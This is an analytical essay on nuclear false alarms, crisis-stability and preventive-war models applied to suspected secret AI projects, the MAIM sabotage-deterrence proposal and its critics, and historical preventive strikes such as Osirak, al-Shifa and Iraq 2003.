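On 9 November 1979, displays at NORAD and other command posts showed a mass Soviet missile attack. Press reports said someone had loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) instead attributes the false alarm to test software, whose simulated attack somehow reached the live displays. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that months of tests had failed to reproduce the fault, and he left open whether a person or a computer had caused it.

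Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, the command post without the president aboard. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but within a minute officers noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally and showed no attack. They judged the alarm false in less than six minutes, according to Brown's explanation to Carter, relayed in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979). The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes. In a real submarine attack, either delay would have used up most or all of the time for a decision.

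The false alarms of 1980 came from a test message that NORAD constantly sent to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A 46-cent chip failed and began to replace some of the zeros with twos.

At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's display showed two missiles, and soon 200. SAC told its bomber crews to start their engines within two minutes. Officers had good reason to doubt the display, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and displays at different command posts showed different attacks. Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, told Carter that the command posts had recognised the error within two or three minutes. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) records that the alarm did not formally end until the threat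 assessment conference closed 32 minutes after the first false display, by which time a real missile would have landed. NORAD installed a software fix, but it failed to stop the error on 6 June, and the crews started their engines again. SAC ended that alert 17 minutes after its first false display.

During one of these alarms, Odom phoned Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at about three in the morning to tell him that 2,200 Soviet missiles were coming. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when Odom rang again to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive dates the calls to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates them to 3 June 1980. June fits better, because that alarm began at 2:26 a.m. and SAC's false displays included 2,020 missiles. If Kimball is right, the alarm reached the White House faster than the doubts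 about it, since officers at the command posts had recognised the error within minutes.

### Petrov in 1983 and the Norwegian rocket in 1995

The next famous alarm was Soviet and came at a much tenser time. Since 1981 the KGB's main objective had been not to miss Western preparations for a nuclear strike, according to a speech by its chairman, Yuri Andropov, published by the National Security Archive (2018). On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. The signals were actually sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had only minutes to assess the warning, and ground radars could not yet check it because missiles would still have been below their horizon. He reported a malfunction. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he also distrusted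 the new satellite system. He could not be sure he was right until some 20 minutes later, when nothing had landed.

Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and officers above him would still have had to assess the warning. But his case is more worrying than the American ones, because the sensors themselves were wrong and the political situation made an attack more plausible.

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a rocket from Norway to study the northern lights. On Russian radar it resembled a missile fired from an American submarine, perhaps to blind Russia's radars before a larger attack. The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Within minutes, further tracking showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Norway had told Moscow about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached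 the radar operators. Specialists disagree about how seriously the Russian leadership took the alarm, which came when relations with the West were fairly good.

### How close the alarms came to war

Hart and Goldwater counted the conferences that NORAD and the other command posts held over 18 months.

| Type of conference | 1979 | January–June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
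| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

All 147 possible threats were harmless, and only four led to a threat assessment conference. Those four were the alarms of 9 November and 3 June, a falling rocket body that a radar misidentified as a missile, and a Soviet training launch with an unusual track. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June alarms had "in no way" brought the United States close to nuclear war. Chambers and colleagues likewise find that officers recognized every past false missile warning as false before it required a presidential decision.

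GAO, which audits the government for Congress, was less reassured, and testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The disagreement is partly about what counts as close. Starting bomber engines is a reversible precaution, and Brown told Carter there was no chance that ambiguous computer information would lead to an irreversible action. But he also told Carter privately that the June failures had weakened his confidence in the computers and that the situation was very serious.

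*Daily Report Item* (Odom, 1978) noted three threat assessment conferences in the first half of 1978, which brings the total to at least seven by mid-1980. None led to a missile attack conference, but the count alone cannot show that they were unlikely to. Even if each had had a 35% chance of leading to one, there would still be a 5% chance that none of the seven did.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan examined how these errors happened. He compared two theories of accidents with the record of American nuclear weapons, including incidents from October 1962, and found that the sociologist Charles Perrow's fitted better. Perrow had argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems with many interacting parts and little slack, because small failures combine in ways nobody foresaw. Some researchers believe instead that organisations can run dangerous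 systems almost without accidents if they have backups, train thoroughly and learn from mistakes.

The alarms of 1979 and 1980 support him in two ways. The test message shows how a safeguard can create a new kind of error. The organisation was also slow to learn. Before November 1979, NORAD officials had recommended a separate computer for tests, but they did not get the money. After that month's alarm, Brown told Carter that new rules had eliminated the possibility of another such incident. The rules dealt with test computers, but seven months later a failed chip caused another false alarm.

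Sagan also argued that the outcome might have been worse if a Soviet missile test had coincided with a false alarm, or if relations had been worse. The state of relations matters a great deal. Suppose that a warning is 1,000 times as likely during a real attack as at any other time. If the odds of an attack beforehand are one to a million, the warning raises the probability of an attack to only 0.1%. If a crisis has already raised the odds to 1 to 100, the same warning raises the probability to 91%. Chambers and colleagues count the international situation among the checks on false alarms, but in a crisis it would make a false alarm more convincing. The American record from 1979 and 1980 is therefore good evidence that officers could catch computer errors in peacetime, but much weaker evidence that they could do so in a crisis.

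### What ended the alarms

In every American alarm described here that was caused by a computer fault, officers could check the display against the sensor data. Satellite data and some radar data went directly to all four command posts as well as through NORAD's computers. After June 1980, SAC changed its orders to require the duty officer, under most conditions, to make this check before alerting bomber crews.

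That comparison was useful only because people were allowed to doubt the computer. Hart and Goldwater recommended that one command continue to decide whether an attack was under way and that another handle the response. Unlike an assessor, someone who has to get bombers off the ground in time has a reason to believe a warning early.

The officers could also wait at little risk. Bombers with their engines running could escape quickly if the attack was real and stand down if it was not, and the submarines were safe either way. If the United States had depended entirely on missiles in silos, waiting would have been much riskier.

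### Which parts of the logic apply to AI

A government that suspects a secret AI project has a similar problem, but the details differ.

| Feature | Missile warning | Suspected AI violation |
|---|---|---|
| Time before it is too late | 15 to 30 minutes | About 3 days for the 10,000-chip site, 29 for the 1,000-chip site |
| Evidence | Engine heat and a radar track | Power use, chip records and informants |
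| Independent check | Radar, within about 15 minutes | Inspection, after days or weeks |
| If the alarm is false | Clear within about half an hour | May stay unclear for months |
| What waiting puts at risk | Missiles in silos and the chain of command | The chance to stop the project |
| What force would achieve | Retaliation | Possibly stopping the project |

The extra time is an advantage. In 1958 the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, asked for an agreed procedure for deciding jointly with the Americans on nuclear retaliation. A State Department official judged that once sensors had detected an attack, there "might be time" to consult. Parties to an AI treaty would usually have time to consult one another, bring in outside experts and question the accused government, and they would not need forces ready to strike within minutes.

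But the checks are slower too. Even the larger site's run lasts about 140 times as long as a missile's flight. Radar confirms a missile attack about halfway through the flight, but the MIRI draft allows five days for answering an inquiry, which is longer than that site's entire run. Relative to the time available, a government could be under as much pressure as a president with a missile warning. The pressure would be much lower with the smaller site, where five days is about a sixth of the run.

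Evidence of a treaty violation would also be harder to dismiss than a missile warning. American officers could trust a clear radar screen because a real attack would almost certainly have shown up on it. If radars detect 99% of attacks, a clear screen cuts the odds of an attack to about a hundredth of what they were. If a satellite search finds only 30% of hidden AI sites, finding nothing cuts the odds of a violation only to 70% of what they were. A second sensor that detects nothing could therefore end a missile alarm, but it would do little to clear a state wrongly suspected of hiding an AI site. The parties would probably need inspectors inside the building to do that.

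An AI alarm also would not end by itself. Half an hour after a missile warning, either warheads have landed or everyone knows it was false. Suspicion of an AI project could last for months, and a government might fear throughout that it was about to lose its last chance to act. Chambers and colleagues discuss a closer nuclear parallel than launch on warning, in which a president at war might consider destroying an enemy's nuclear weapons before they were used. The president could have hours or days to decide, the intelligence about the enemy's intentions would often be ambiguous, and waiting would raise the chance of further nuclear strikes. The "hair-trigger" criticism that RAND researchers have made of MAIM also concerns this fear of losing the last chance to act.

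Submarines made it safer to wait because retaliation works even if it comes late. An AI project has to be stopped before it finishes, because the violator can copy the finished model elsewhere. Forces that survive an attack preserve the threat of punishment, which may deter a government from cheating, but they cannot undo a completed training run. For AI, the equivalent of a bomber with its engines running would be a step that keeps the project from finishing while inspectors check the evidence, and that can be reversed if the suspicion is wrong.

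Such steps should not look like preparations for an attack. After the November 1979 alarm, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The following June, reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see an American alert on their warning systems and respond with an alert of their own. An official could say only that he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. A request for access to a data centre is much less likely to provoke such a response than preparations for sabotage would be.

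The 1995 alarm suggests an easier precaution. States could declare large but permitted computing projects in advance, as Norway declared its rocket launch, and make sure the notice reaches the analysts who watch for violations.

The comparison with silos becomes much closer if governments believe a finished AI system could disable their weapons or command networks. Waiting would then threaten their ability to retaliate as well as their chance to stop the project, and they would have the same reason to act early that led the United States to adopt launch on warning. It is uncertain whether an AI system could disable a submarine fleet, but a government might act out of fear that it could.

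## Why each side may strike first when AI projects can be sabotaged

A state that expects an attack may decide to attack first, even if both sides would prefer peace. The American economist Thomas Schelling called this danger the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack" in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), published when each superpower feared that a surprise attack could destroy its bombers on the ground. His example is a householder who comes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, the householder may guess the burglar thinks so, and either may fire in self-defence.

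States that threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects might attack first for two reasons. A state attacks preemptively because it believes the other side is about to attack, and preventively to stop a rival from becoming stronger later.

### A small model of mutual fear

Suppose a state loses d if its rival attacks first, and a if it attacks first itself. Striking first still has a cost, because the rival will probably retaliate with whatever survives. If neither side attacks, the state loses nothing. Waiting therefore costs d multiplied by the chance that the rival attacks, and the state does better to strike when

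chance of an attack by the rival > a ÷ d.

With a = 4 and d = 10, the state should strike if it thinks an attack is more than 40% likely. If it could halve the damage from a surprise attack, d would fall to 5 and the threshold would rise to 80%. If a surprise attack did no more damage than a war the state started itself, it would never gain by striking first. When neither side would gain by striking first in a crisis, they have crisis stability.

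The rival makes the same calculation, so each side's fear adds to the other's. Suppose neither side knows the other's cost of striking first, a, which is equally likely to take any value between 2 and 12. Each also thinks there is a 25% chance that the other will attack regardless. With d = 10, a state facing a 25% risk strikes if its own cost is below 2.5, which is true for 5% of the possible values. Including those states raises the chance of an attack to about 29%. At that risk, states with costs of up to 2.9 also strike, which raises the chance further, until it settles at 40%.

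| Chance that the rival attacks whatever happens | Total chance of attack if d = 10 | Total chance of attack if d = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 25% | 40% | 25% |
| 30% | 53% | 30% |
| 40% | 70% | 40% |

In an example with invented numbers, a rise in suspicion from 20% to 25% doubles the total risk when a surprise attack would do great damage. The same rise has no further effect if the attack would do half as much damage.

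The political scientist Robert Powell refined this argument in "Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age" (1989) by giving states the option of backing down. He found that a crisis can stay peaceful even when striking first is an advantage, because a frightened state can concede instead. For an AI project, backing down might mean pausing a training run or admitting inspectors. A state would be reluctant to do either if it thought its rival would use the time to get ahead.

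In "War as a Commitment Problem" (2006), Powell asked when a peaceful deal can hold. Suppose two equally strong states are dividing something worth 100. War would cost each of them 20, and the winner would take everything. Each state has a 50% chance of winning, or 80% if it strikes first. Each can then expect 80 − 20 = 60 from striking first, and no division of 100 gives both of them 60. If striking first raised the chance of winning only to 60%, each could expect 40, and an even split would satisfy both. In this example, a deal can hold only if war costs each side at least as much as striking first would add to its expected winnings.

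Karl Mueller of RAND, an American research organisation, points out in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that some ways of attacking AI targets need very little investment. This is worrying because an attacker might then try sabotage even if it was unlikely to succeed.

### The MAIM proposal

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rivals will be tempted to attack each other's AI projects whether or not anyone plans for it, and that governments could turn this temptation into a fairly stable form of deterrence. The paper calls this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

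They argue that if one state alone had superintelligence, it could quickly develop weapons that overwhelmed its rivals, perhaps even their nuclear forces, and the rivals could not rely on a promise that it wouldn't. If the state lost control of the system, its rivals would be in danger anyway. The rivals would therefore have a strong reason to stop the project before it finished, and they would probably be able to. Leading AI projects need huge data centres that give off a lot of heat and are hard to put underground. Many laboratories have weak security, and the supply of advanced chips is easy to disrupt. A state that understood this would see little point in trying to dominate. The threatened sabotage ranges from covert interference with a training run to physical damage to data centres.

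Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, their reply to critics, describes this as the most plausible way for one state to leap far ahead of its rivals, and also as a plausible way to lose control of the resulting system.

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which each superpower could devastate the other even after absorbing a nuclear attack. Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, but under MAIM a state acts before its rival's project succeeds, so the threat doesn't depend on weapons that survive a first strike. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the risk of sabotage can discourage a project even if nobody can trace the saboteur.

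They call this preemption and compare it with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Most of it would be preventive by Mueller's definitions, because the rival is about to become much stronger but not necessarily about to attack. Mueller notes in Kreps and colleagues that a preemptive war may be legal, but a merely preventive one usually isn't.

MAIM also includes measures to make it less dangerous. Governments would explain in advance which projects they considered threatening and how their response might escalate, and they would discuss these limits with one another and revise them over time. They would avoid protecting AI sites so heavily that rivals saw it as a drastic escalation, and they would let one another verify what data centres were doing. Hendrycks and Khoja hope the arrangement would hold for some years, until states could build something easier to verify. This is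 a more modest claim than the comparison with nuclear deterrence suggests.

### Objections to MAIM

A government that adopted MAIM would have to decide when to attack. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrast this with nuclear deterrence, where a missile launch is unmistakable. AI progresses in many small steps, none of which obviously justifies an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an intelligence recursion is a clear enough line, and that deterrence can work without a precise one. American generals have indicated that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Nobody knows exactly how destructive it would have to be, but rivals still seem to be deterred.

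This comparison is only partly convincing. Everyone would notice a national blackout, so a vague threat still leaves the most important cases clear. But the share of AI research done by machines can rise gradually inside a building, and other governments may not notice. Vagueness is also dangerous in Schelling's model, because a state that can't tell whether its ordinary research has crossed a rival's line will think an attack more likely and have more reason to strike first.

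David Abecassis, who helped write the MIRI draft treaty, objects that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months or years. They add that if those projections are wrong, better transparency would still let states agree on an earlier line with a wider safety margin. The MIRI draft's limit on training compute is such a line, but states would have to enforce it against projects that were probably still harmless.

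Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr, writing for RAND in March 2025, were more worried about poor intelligence. Mazarr restates their argument in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Neither side could tell when the other's project was about to become dangerous, so each would watch the other obsessively and could easily misread what it saw. They warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

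Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they say this is true of any race to superintelligence. They are right that dropping the doctrine would not help states learn more about each other's projects. But under MAIM, states are meant to prepare attacks and let their rivals know it, and a rival that sees these preparations may not be able to tell whether they are a deterrent or a plan to attack. The doctrine is therefore safer than an ordinary race only if the transparency measures come with it. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the more stable forms of MAIM would include verification and enforcement, which would make it a lot like a treaty.

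Critics also doubt that states would carry out the threat. According to Mazarr, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear policy review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might decide that nuclear war was a greater danger than American dominance. Attacking a data centre would look outrageous while most governments regard AI training as normal.

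Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as officials understand what superintelligence could do, and remark that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also argue that cyber commands already prepare attacks on rivals' technology, so they would need little persuading to prepare attacks on AI projects. This makes threats of covert sabotage fairly credible. But Mueller observes that attacks subtle enough to deny may also achieve less. A state's rivals might believe only the threats that are too weak to stop a project, because stronger ones would be too dangerous to carry out.

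Retaliation in kind may do little to restrain a state that is losing the race. It might willingly give up its own AI programme to destroy a rival's better one, which Mueller compares to trading a rook for a queen. The leading state would then have to threaten something worse than an attack on data centres, which would carry a greater risk of war.

The remaining objection is that sabotage might only delay a determined rival. Wildeford and Delaney note that a state can rebuild data centres and move training elsewhere. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr add that a state gains little by giving in, because stopping its programme would leave it about as badly off as losing it to sabotage. Under the condition for deterrence from inspection games, a state faces no penalty for racing if it would be no worse off after sabotage than after stopping voluntarily, and even certain detection would then give it no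 reason to stop. In practice it would also lose equipment and money, so the penalty is not quite zero.

Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any state would race at all costs, but argue that MAIM would help even if one did. That state would have to spend resources protecting its project, and might choose less dangerous research methods to avoid provoking an attack. If it ignored repeated warnings and hardened its sites, others would know that its intentions were hostile.

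Delay is useful when more time is needed, since a few extra months could allow an inspection or a negotiation. The argument about intentions is much weaker, because a state that hardens its data centres out of fear looks the same as one that hardens them because it plans to dominate others. A rival that mistakes the first for the second may attack out of fear, like Schelling's householder. MAIM may also encourage speed and secrecy because, as Mazarr points out, a state that reaches superintelligence before its rivals strike may be able to prevent them from striking.

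### When a preventive attack becomes likely

The same model covers preventive attacks if the state compares what it would lose by striking (a) with what it would lose if its rival became dominant (L). The state does better to strike when the chance of the rival achieving dominance exceeds a ÷ L. With a = 4, that threshold is 13% if L = 30 and 67% if L = 6.

Much of the disagreement about preventive war is about the size of L. Many of the studies examine how much power a state would gain by being the first to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. James Fearon, a political scientist writing in Kreps and colleagues, thinks AGI would not let a state conquer a well-prepared nuclear power. The attacker would have to destroy almost every enemy weapon at once, using a plan it could never test under real conditions.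 The defender could use decoys, vary its routines and disconnect important systems from outside networks. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* also concludes that people easily overstate the military advantage of having AGI first.

Wildeford and Delaney add that progress may stay gradual, so that nobody gets far ahead, and that a state could steal the leader's model. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an intelligence recursion could turn a small lead in time into a large lead in capability. No government can rule this out, and Fearon's argument depends on nuclear forces whose vulnerability to future AI is uncertain. So L could plausibly be very large or quite modest.

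Leaders' beliefs about L will matter more than its true value. Mueller gives the example of Japan, whose leaders started a disastrous war in 1941 because they thought their position was becoming hopeless. Chinese leaders who expected to lose the race to AGI decisively might feel the same. But they might prefer to let the Americans build AGI first, then copy the technology and put it to better use, in which case attacking American laboratories would destroy what they hoped to copy. Mueller advises the leading state not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its military power. He admits that the US government has little influence over such claims, because companies have strong reasons to make them when seeking investors.

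Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examined three scenarios and judged preventive war unlikely. They found that a state would be more likely to go to war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. In terms of the model, this may be because a state that already had AGI might be able to attack with less harm to itself, so its *a* would be low, and it would know exactly what it stood to lose. A state trying to prevent a monopoly would have to attack a strong rival on uncertain evidence.

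If they are right, an AI treaty would have to deal with a danger that lasts beyond the breakout time. A violator that succeeded might attack the other parties' AI projects to keep them from catching up. The parties would know this beforehand, which would raise L and give them more reason to act early.

### Models and exercises about time pressure

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, uses game theory to study how the United States and China might behave. His simplest model is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate whatever the other does, though both would do better if they both cooperated. In this model, mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the states end up sabotaging each other. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives example payoffs for the same kind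 of dilemma, where each state chooses whether to race. If neither races, each gets 3; if both race, each gets 2; if only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each state does better by racing whatever the other does, because 4 beats 3 and 2 beats 0.

Root then added AI-based "wonder weapons", repeated encounters and the possibility of preemptive strikes, and each made the situation less stable. The result for repeated encounters is surprising, because repetition usually helps cooperation by exposing cheaters to later retaliation. But a state worries less about retaliation if it expects a breakthrough to settle the contest permanently. RAND also built a model for comparing strategies, which assumes that states decide whether to accelerate AGI development by weighing the perceived benefits of being first against the perceived risks.

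Cooperation became more promising when Root included risks that threaten both sides, such as loss of control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's payoffs show why. Suppose the risk of catastrophe lowers each state's payoff by 1.5 on average if one of them races, and by 2.5 if both do. Racing alone then yields 2.5, which is less than the 3 from mutual restraint, so a state that trusts its rival to hold back should do the same. But if it expects the rival to race, holding back yields −1.5 and racing yields −0.5, so it should race too.

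People in simulated crises also respond to how much time they think they have. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a RAND exercise called Two Moonshots, in which participants acted as advisers to the American president. They first learned that China had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months, and later that an American company claimed to have reached AGI and wanted government support.

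The participants disagreed about what AGI meant, and so about how much time was left to respond. Those who thought it would give the first state to develop it a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing normal government procedures. They were also more open to options that could help American AI but destabilise relations with China. Participants who worried more about threats to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. The imaginary crisis had a stated deadline a year away, far longer than the three days a hidden 10,000-chip site would need to reach the MIRI draft's limit.

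Exercises like these can't show how often real leaders would attack. The sessions last only two hours, according to Girven, which probably adds to the pressure. They still show where the pressure came from. Participants had the same reports but disagreed about how urgent the situation was because they held different assumptions about AGI. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that developers of another strategy game saw teams playing governments that were falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the front-runner from deploying radically transformative AI.

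### Vulnerable or resilient AI sites

The debate about MAIM leads to a practical choice between leaving AI sites open to attack and protecting them. The best argument for leaving them open is that rivals can then wait before deciding whether to strike. Suppose a state sees a 20% chance that its rival will achieve dominance, and that it would lose L = 30 if this happened and a = 4 if it struck. If the rival's data centres will stay vulnerable, the state can wait until the evidence is clear and strike only if it has to, for an expected loss of 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. If the data centres will soon be too well protected to attack, doing nothing has an expected loss of 0.2 × 30 = 6, so the state does better to strike now and lose 4. Protecting a site could therefore provoke an attack before the protection is complete.

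The opposing argument, which comes from Schelling, is that vulnerable sites give each state more to fear from a surprise attack and so more reason to act early. Mazarr says Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards, because nuclear peace rested on each side's inability to gain from a first strike. He proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium" in which the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, watch each other closely, and keep investing so as not to fall far behind. Above all, they would make their AI industries and societies able to withstand attacks. He thinks superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, so no single moment would offer one side total victory. If he is wrong about that, the proposal is weaker, though resilience would still limit the damage.

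*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes something similar for the United States. The country would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, so that it could avoid disaster however AGI develops. The strategy does not, however, try to win the race or slow it down.

Mueller, writing in Kreps and colleagues, notes that states have to pay for most of their resilience in advance, and that an attacker can choose whatever they left unprotected. Private companies may also resist resilience measures that slow them down. But keeping AI infrastructure deliberately vulnerable would not be easy either, because American infrastructure is large, has many duplicate parts and mostly belongs to several private firms.

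What the states protect matters a great deal for a treaty. Suppose that protecting AI sites halves both the damage from an attack on them and the chance that an attack stops a dangerous project. Protecting weapons, command links and power grids makes a rival's dominance less disastrous, cutting L from 30 to 10. The table gives the probability above which a state should strike if it must decide immediately.

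| What both states protect | Strike if an attack is more likely than | Strike if the rival's dominance is more likely than | Chance that a strike stops a real violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40% | 13% | Unchanged |
| AI sites | 80% | 27% | Halved |
| Weapons, command links and power grids | 40% | 40% | Unchanged |
| Both | 80% | 80% | Halved |

Protecting everything would do the most to prevent war, but it would also hinder enforcement the most, because a data centre that can survive an unjustified attack can also survive a justified one. If the protection halves the net benefit of striking a real violator, the evidence threshold in the earlier example rises from 33% to 50%, so enforcers would need more evidence to justify a strike that achieved less. Mazarr's proposal also includes hiding and dispersing AI infrastructure, but under the MIRI draft, a site that a state hid for protection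 would look just like a violation.

Parties to a treaty would do better to protect their weapons, command links and power grids while leaving their data centres open to inspectors. They would then have less reason to panic about a suspected violation, and enforcement could still work. They would still fear a surprise attack on their data centres. The promise not to attack that Mazarr proposes could reduce this fear, but it conflicts with the MIRI draft, which allows force as a last resort ("Protective Action"). The parties could resolve this by limiting the promise to declared sites that inspectors can visit. States would then have a good reason to declare their data centres, because the promise would not cover hidden ones.

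## Past attacks on suspected weapons programmes

Governments have acted before on uncertain evidence of secret weapons, and the results are on record. Five cases since 1981 are the most useful. The main questions about each are what evidence the attackers had, how sure they were, how long they waited, whether they were right, and what happened next. A mistake in one case often changed how governments read the evidence in a later one.

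### Osirak, 1981

On 7 June 1981, Israeli jets destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France was building near Baghdad. Israeli leaders were convinced that Saddam Hussein wanted to use it to make plutonium for a bomb. They had spent several years trying other methods. Peter Ford's study for the US Air Force, *Israel's Attack on Osiraq*, describes their attempts at diplomatic pressure. In 1979, saboteurs, presumably Israeli, blew up reactor parts in France. Israel's deadline was the day the reactor started running, because bombing it after that could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad.

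Israeli leaders were probably right about Saddam's nuclear ambitions but overestimated the threat from the Osirak reactor. Reiter argues in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* that the reactor was poorly equipped to produce plutonium. French technicians and IAEA inspectors would probably have noticed an attempt to divert material, according to Hot Air's *The Osirak attack backfired and so will an attack on Iran* (2012).

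Iraq was already fighting a war with Iran and did not retaliate. Israel said the raid had set Iraq back by at least a decade, and many Western officials came to agree, USC Dornsife notes. *Revisiting Osirak*, a later study by Braut-Hegghammer using Iraqi sources, found that the attack triggered a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. The attack also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, but ten years later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

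A little arithmetic shows how a strike can destroy its target and still bring a weapon closer. Suppose a programme needs R more years at its present pace, a strike destroys D years of work, and the government then multiplies its effort by m. The programme now needs (R + D) ÷ m years, so the strike delays it only if

D > (m − 1) × R.

If R is 10 and D is 4, a government that doubles its effort finishes in 7 years, three years sooner than without the strike. If R is 1 and D is still 4, it finishes in 2.5 years, 18 months later than without the strike. An early strike is therefore more likely to backfire than a late one, and Iraq's effort in 1981 was at a very early stage. But nobody can know how fast Iraq would have moved if Israel had not attacked the reactor, so the size of the effect is a guess.

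Ford defends such strikes because they buy time and attract international attention. He adds that the benefit came only once, because later targets are likely to be dispersed or better protected. After 1981 other governments made poor use of the time. In November 1990 American intelligence agencies thought Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War they learned that it had been much closer, according to the WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of the official American inquiry into later intelligence failures. The analysts had missed a large violation and were determined not to be fooled again.

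### The al-Shifa factory, 1998

Al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in East Africa on 7 August 1998, killing more than 200 people. Thirteen days later, American cruise missiles destroyed al-Shifa, a pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan. American officials said the factory was connected to Osama bin Laden and to the production of VX, a nerve agent.

The main physical evidence was a soil sample that a CIA agent had collected near the factory. It tested positive for EMPTA, a chemical used to make VX. In 2000 President Clinton asked whether the CIA had chosen the wrong target. Clarke and McCarthy (2000), in *Response to the President Concerning the Al-Shifa Target*, forwarded a reply from his national security adviser, Samuel Berger, who still thought the strike had been right and described the information as "incomplete, but persuasive".

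His memo lists several other links, but some of them depended on the soil sample. The agencies had inferred partly from the sample that the factory belonged to the Sudanese military corporation responsible for chemical weapons, so treating the sample and the corporate link as separate signs meant counting some of the evidence twice. Other links were weak in themselves, such as the fact that the factory's manager lived in a house where bin Laden had once lived.

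The case soon weakened. American officials had said they knew of no commercial products from the factory, but it made medicines, The Independent reported. They also did not know that the businessman Salah Idris had bought it earlier that year. Samples that a chemist later took from 13 places at the site, including the septic tank, contained no trace of EMPTA or its breakdown product, according to the World Socialist Web Site (1999). Berger's memo dismisses this as a challenge mounted by the owner, but the American government never released details of its own test. The New York Review of Books points out that later court testimony supported the claim that al-Qaeda had worked on chemical weapons in Khartoum. That makes the suspicion more reasonable but doesn't place the work at al-Shifa, and the alarm was probably false.

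The United States could have checked more before attacking. According to *Analytical credibility* (Rouhi, 1999), the agent took the sample two months before the attack and the laboratory analysed it a month later. That left about a month to take a second sample or find out who owned the building. The United States was in a hurry because of the embassy bombings, which had little to do with anything happening at the factory. Sudan could not strike back, and could only protest and ask for an inspection. Human Rights Watch (1998) also called for an inspection, and asked the United States to compensate the injured and the family of the person killed.

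### Iraq, 2003

The invasion of Iraq was much larger than a strike on a single site, but it shows most clearly how intelligence agencies can become confident of something false. In October 2002 they judged that Iraq had biological weapons and had resumed making chemical weapons. They also judged, with "moderate confidence", that it was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Investigators searched the country after the invasion and found that all three judgements were wrong.

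The WMD Commission traced much of the failure to the way analysts treated evidence against their view. The analysts first guessed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, which was reasonable because it had used chemical weapons before and had hidden a nuclear programme in the 1980s. Over time they began to presume it, and wanted proof that Iraq did *not* have the weapons.

The nuclear case depended heavily on aluminium tubes that Iraq was trying to buy. Most agencies thought they were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. But they had the same material and exactly the same dimensions as the tubes in artillery rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said they were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story. In terms of likelihood ratios, they gave evidence of guilt a ratio above 1 and evidence of innocence a ratio of about 1 or higher, which makes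 anyone more confident whatever the evidence is.

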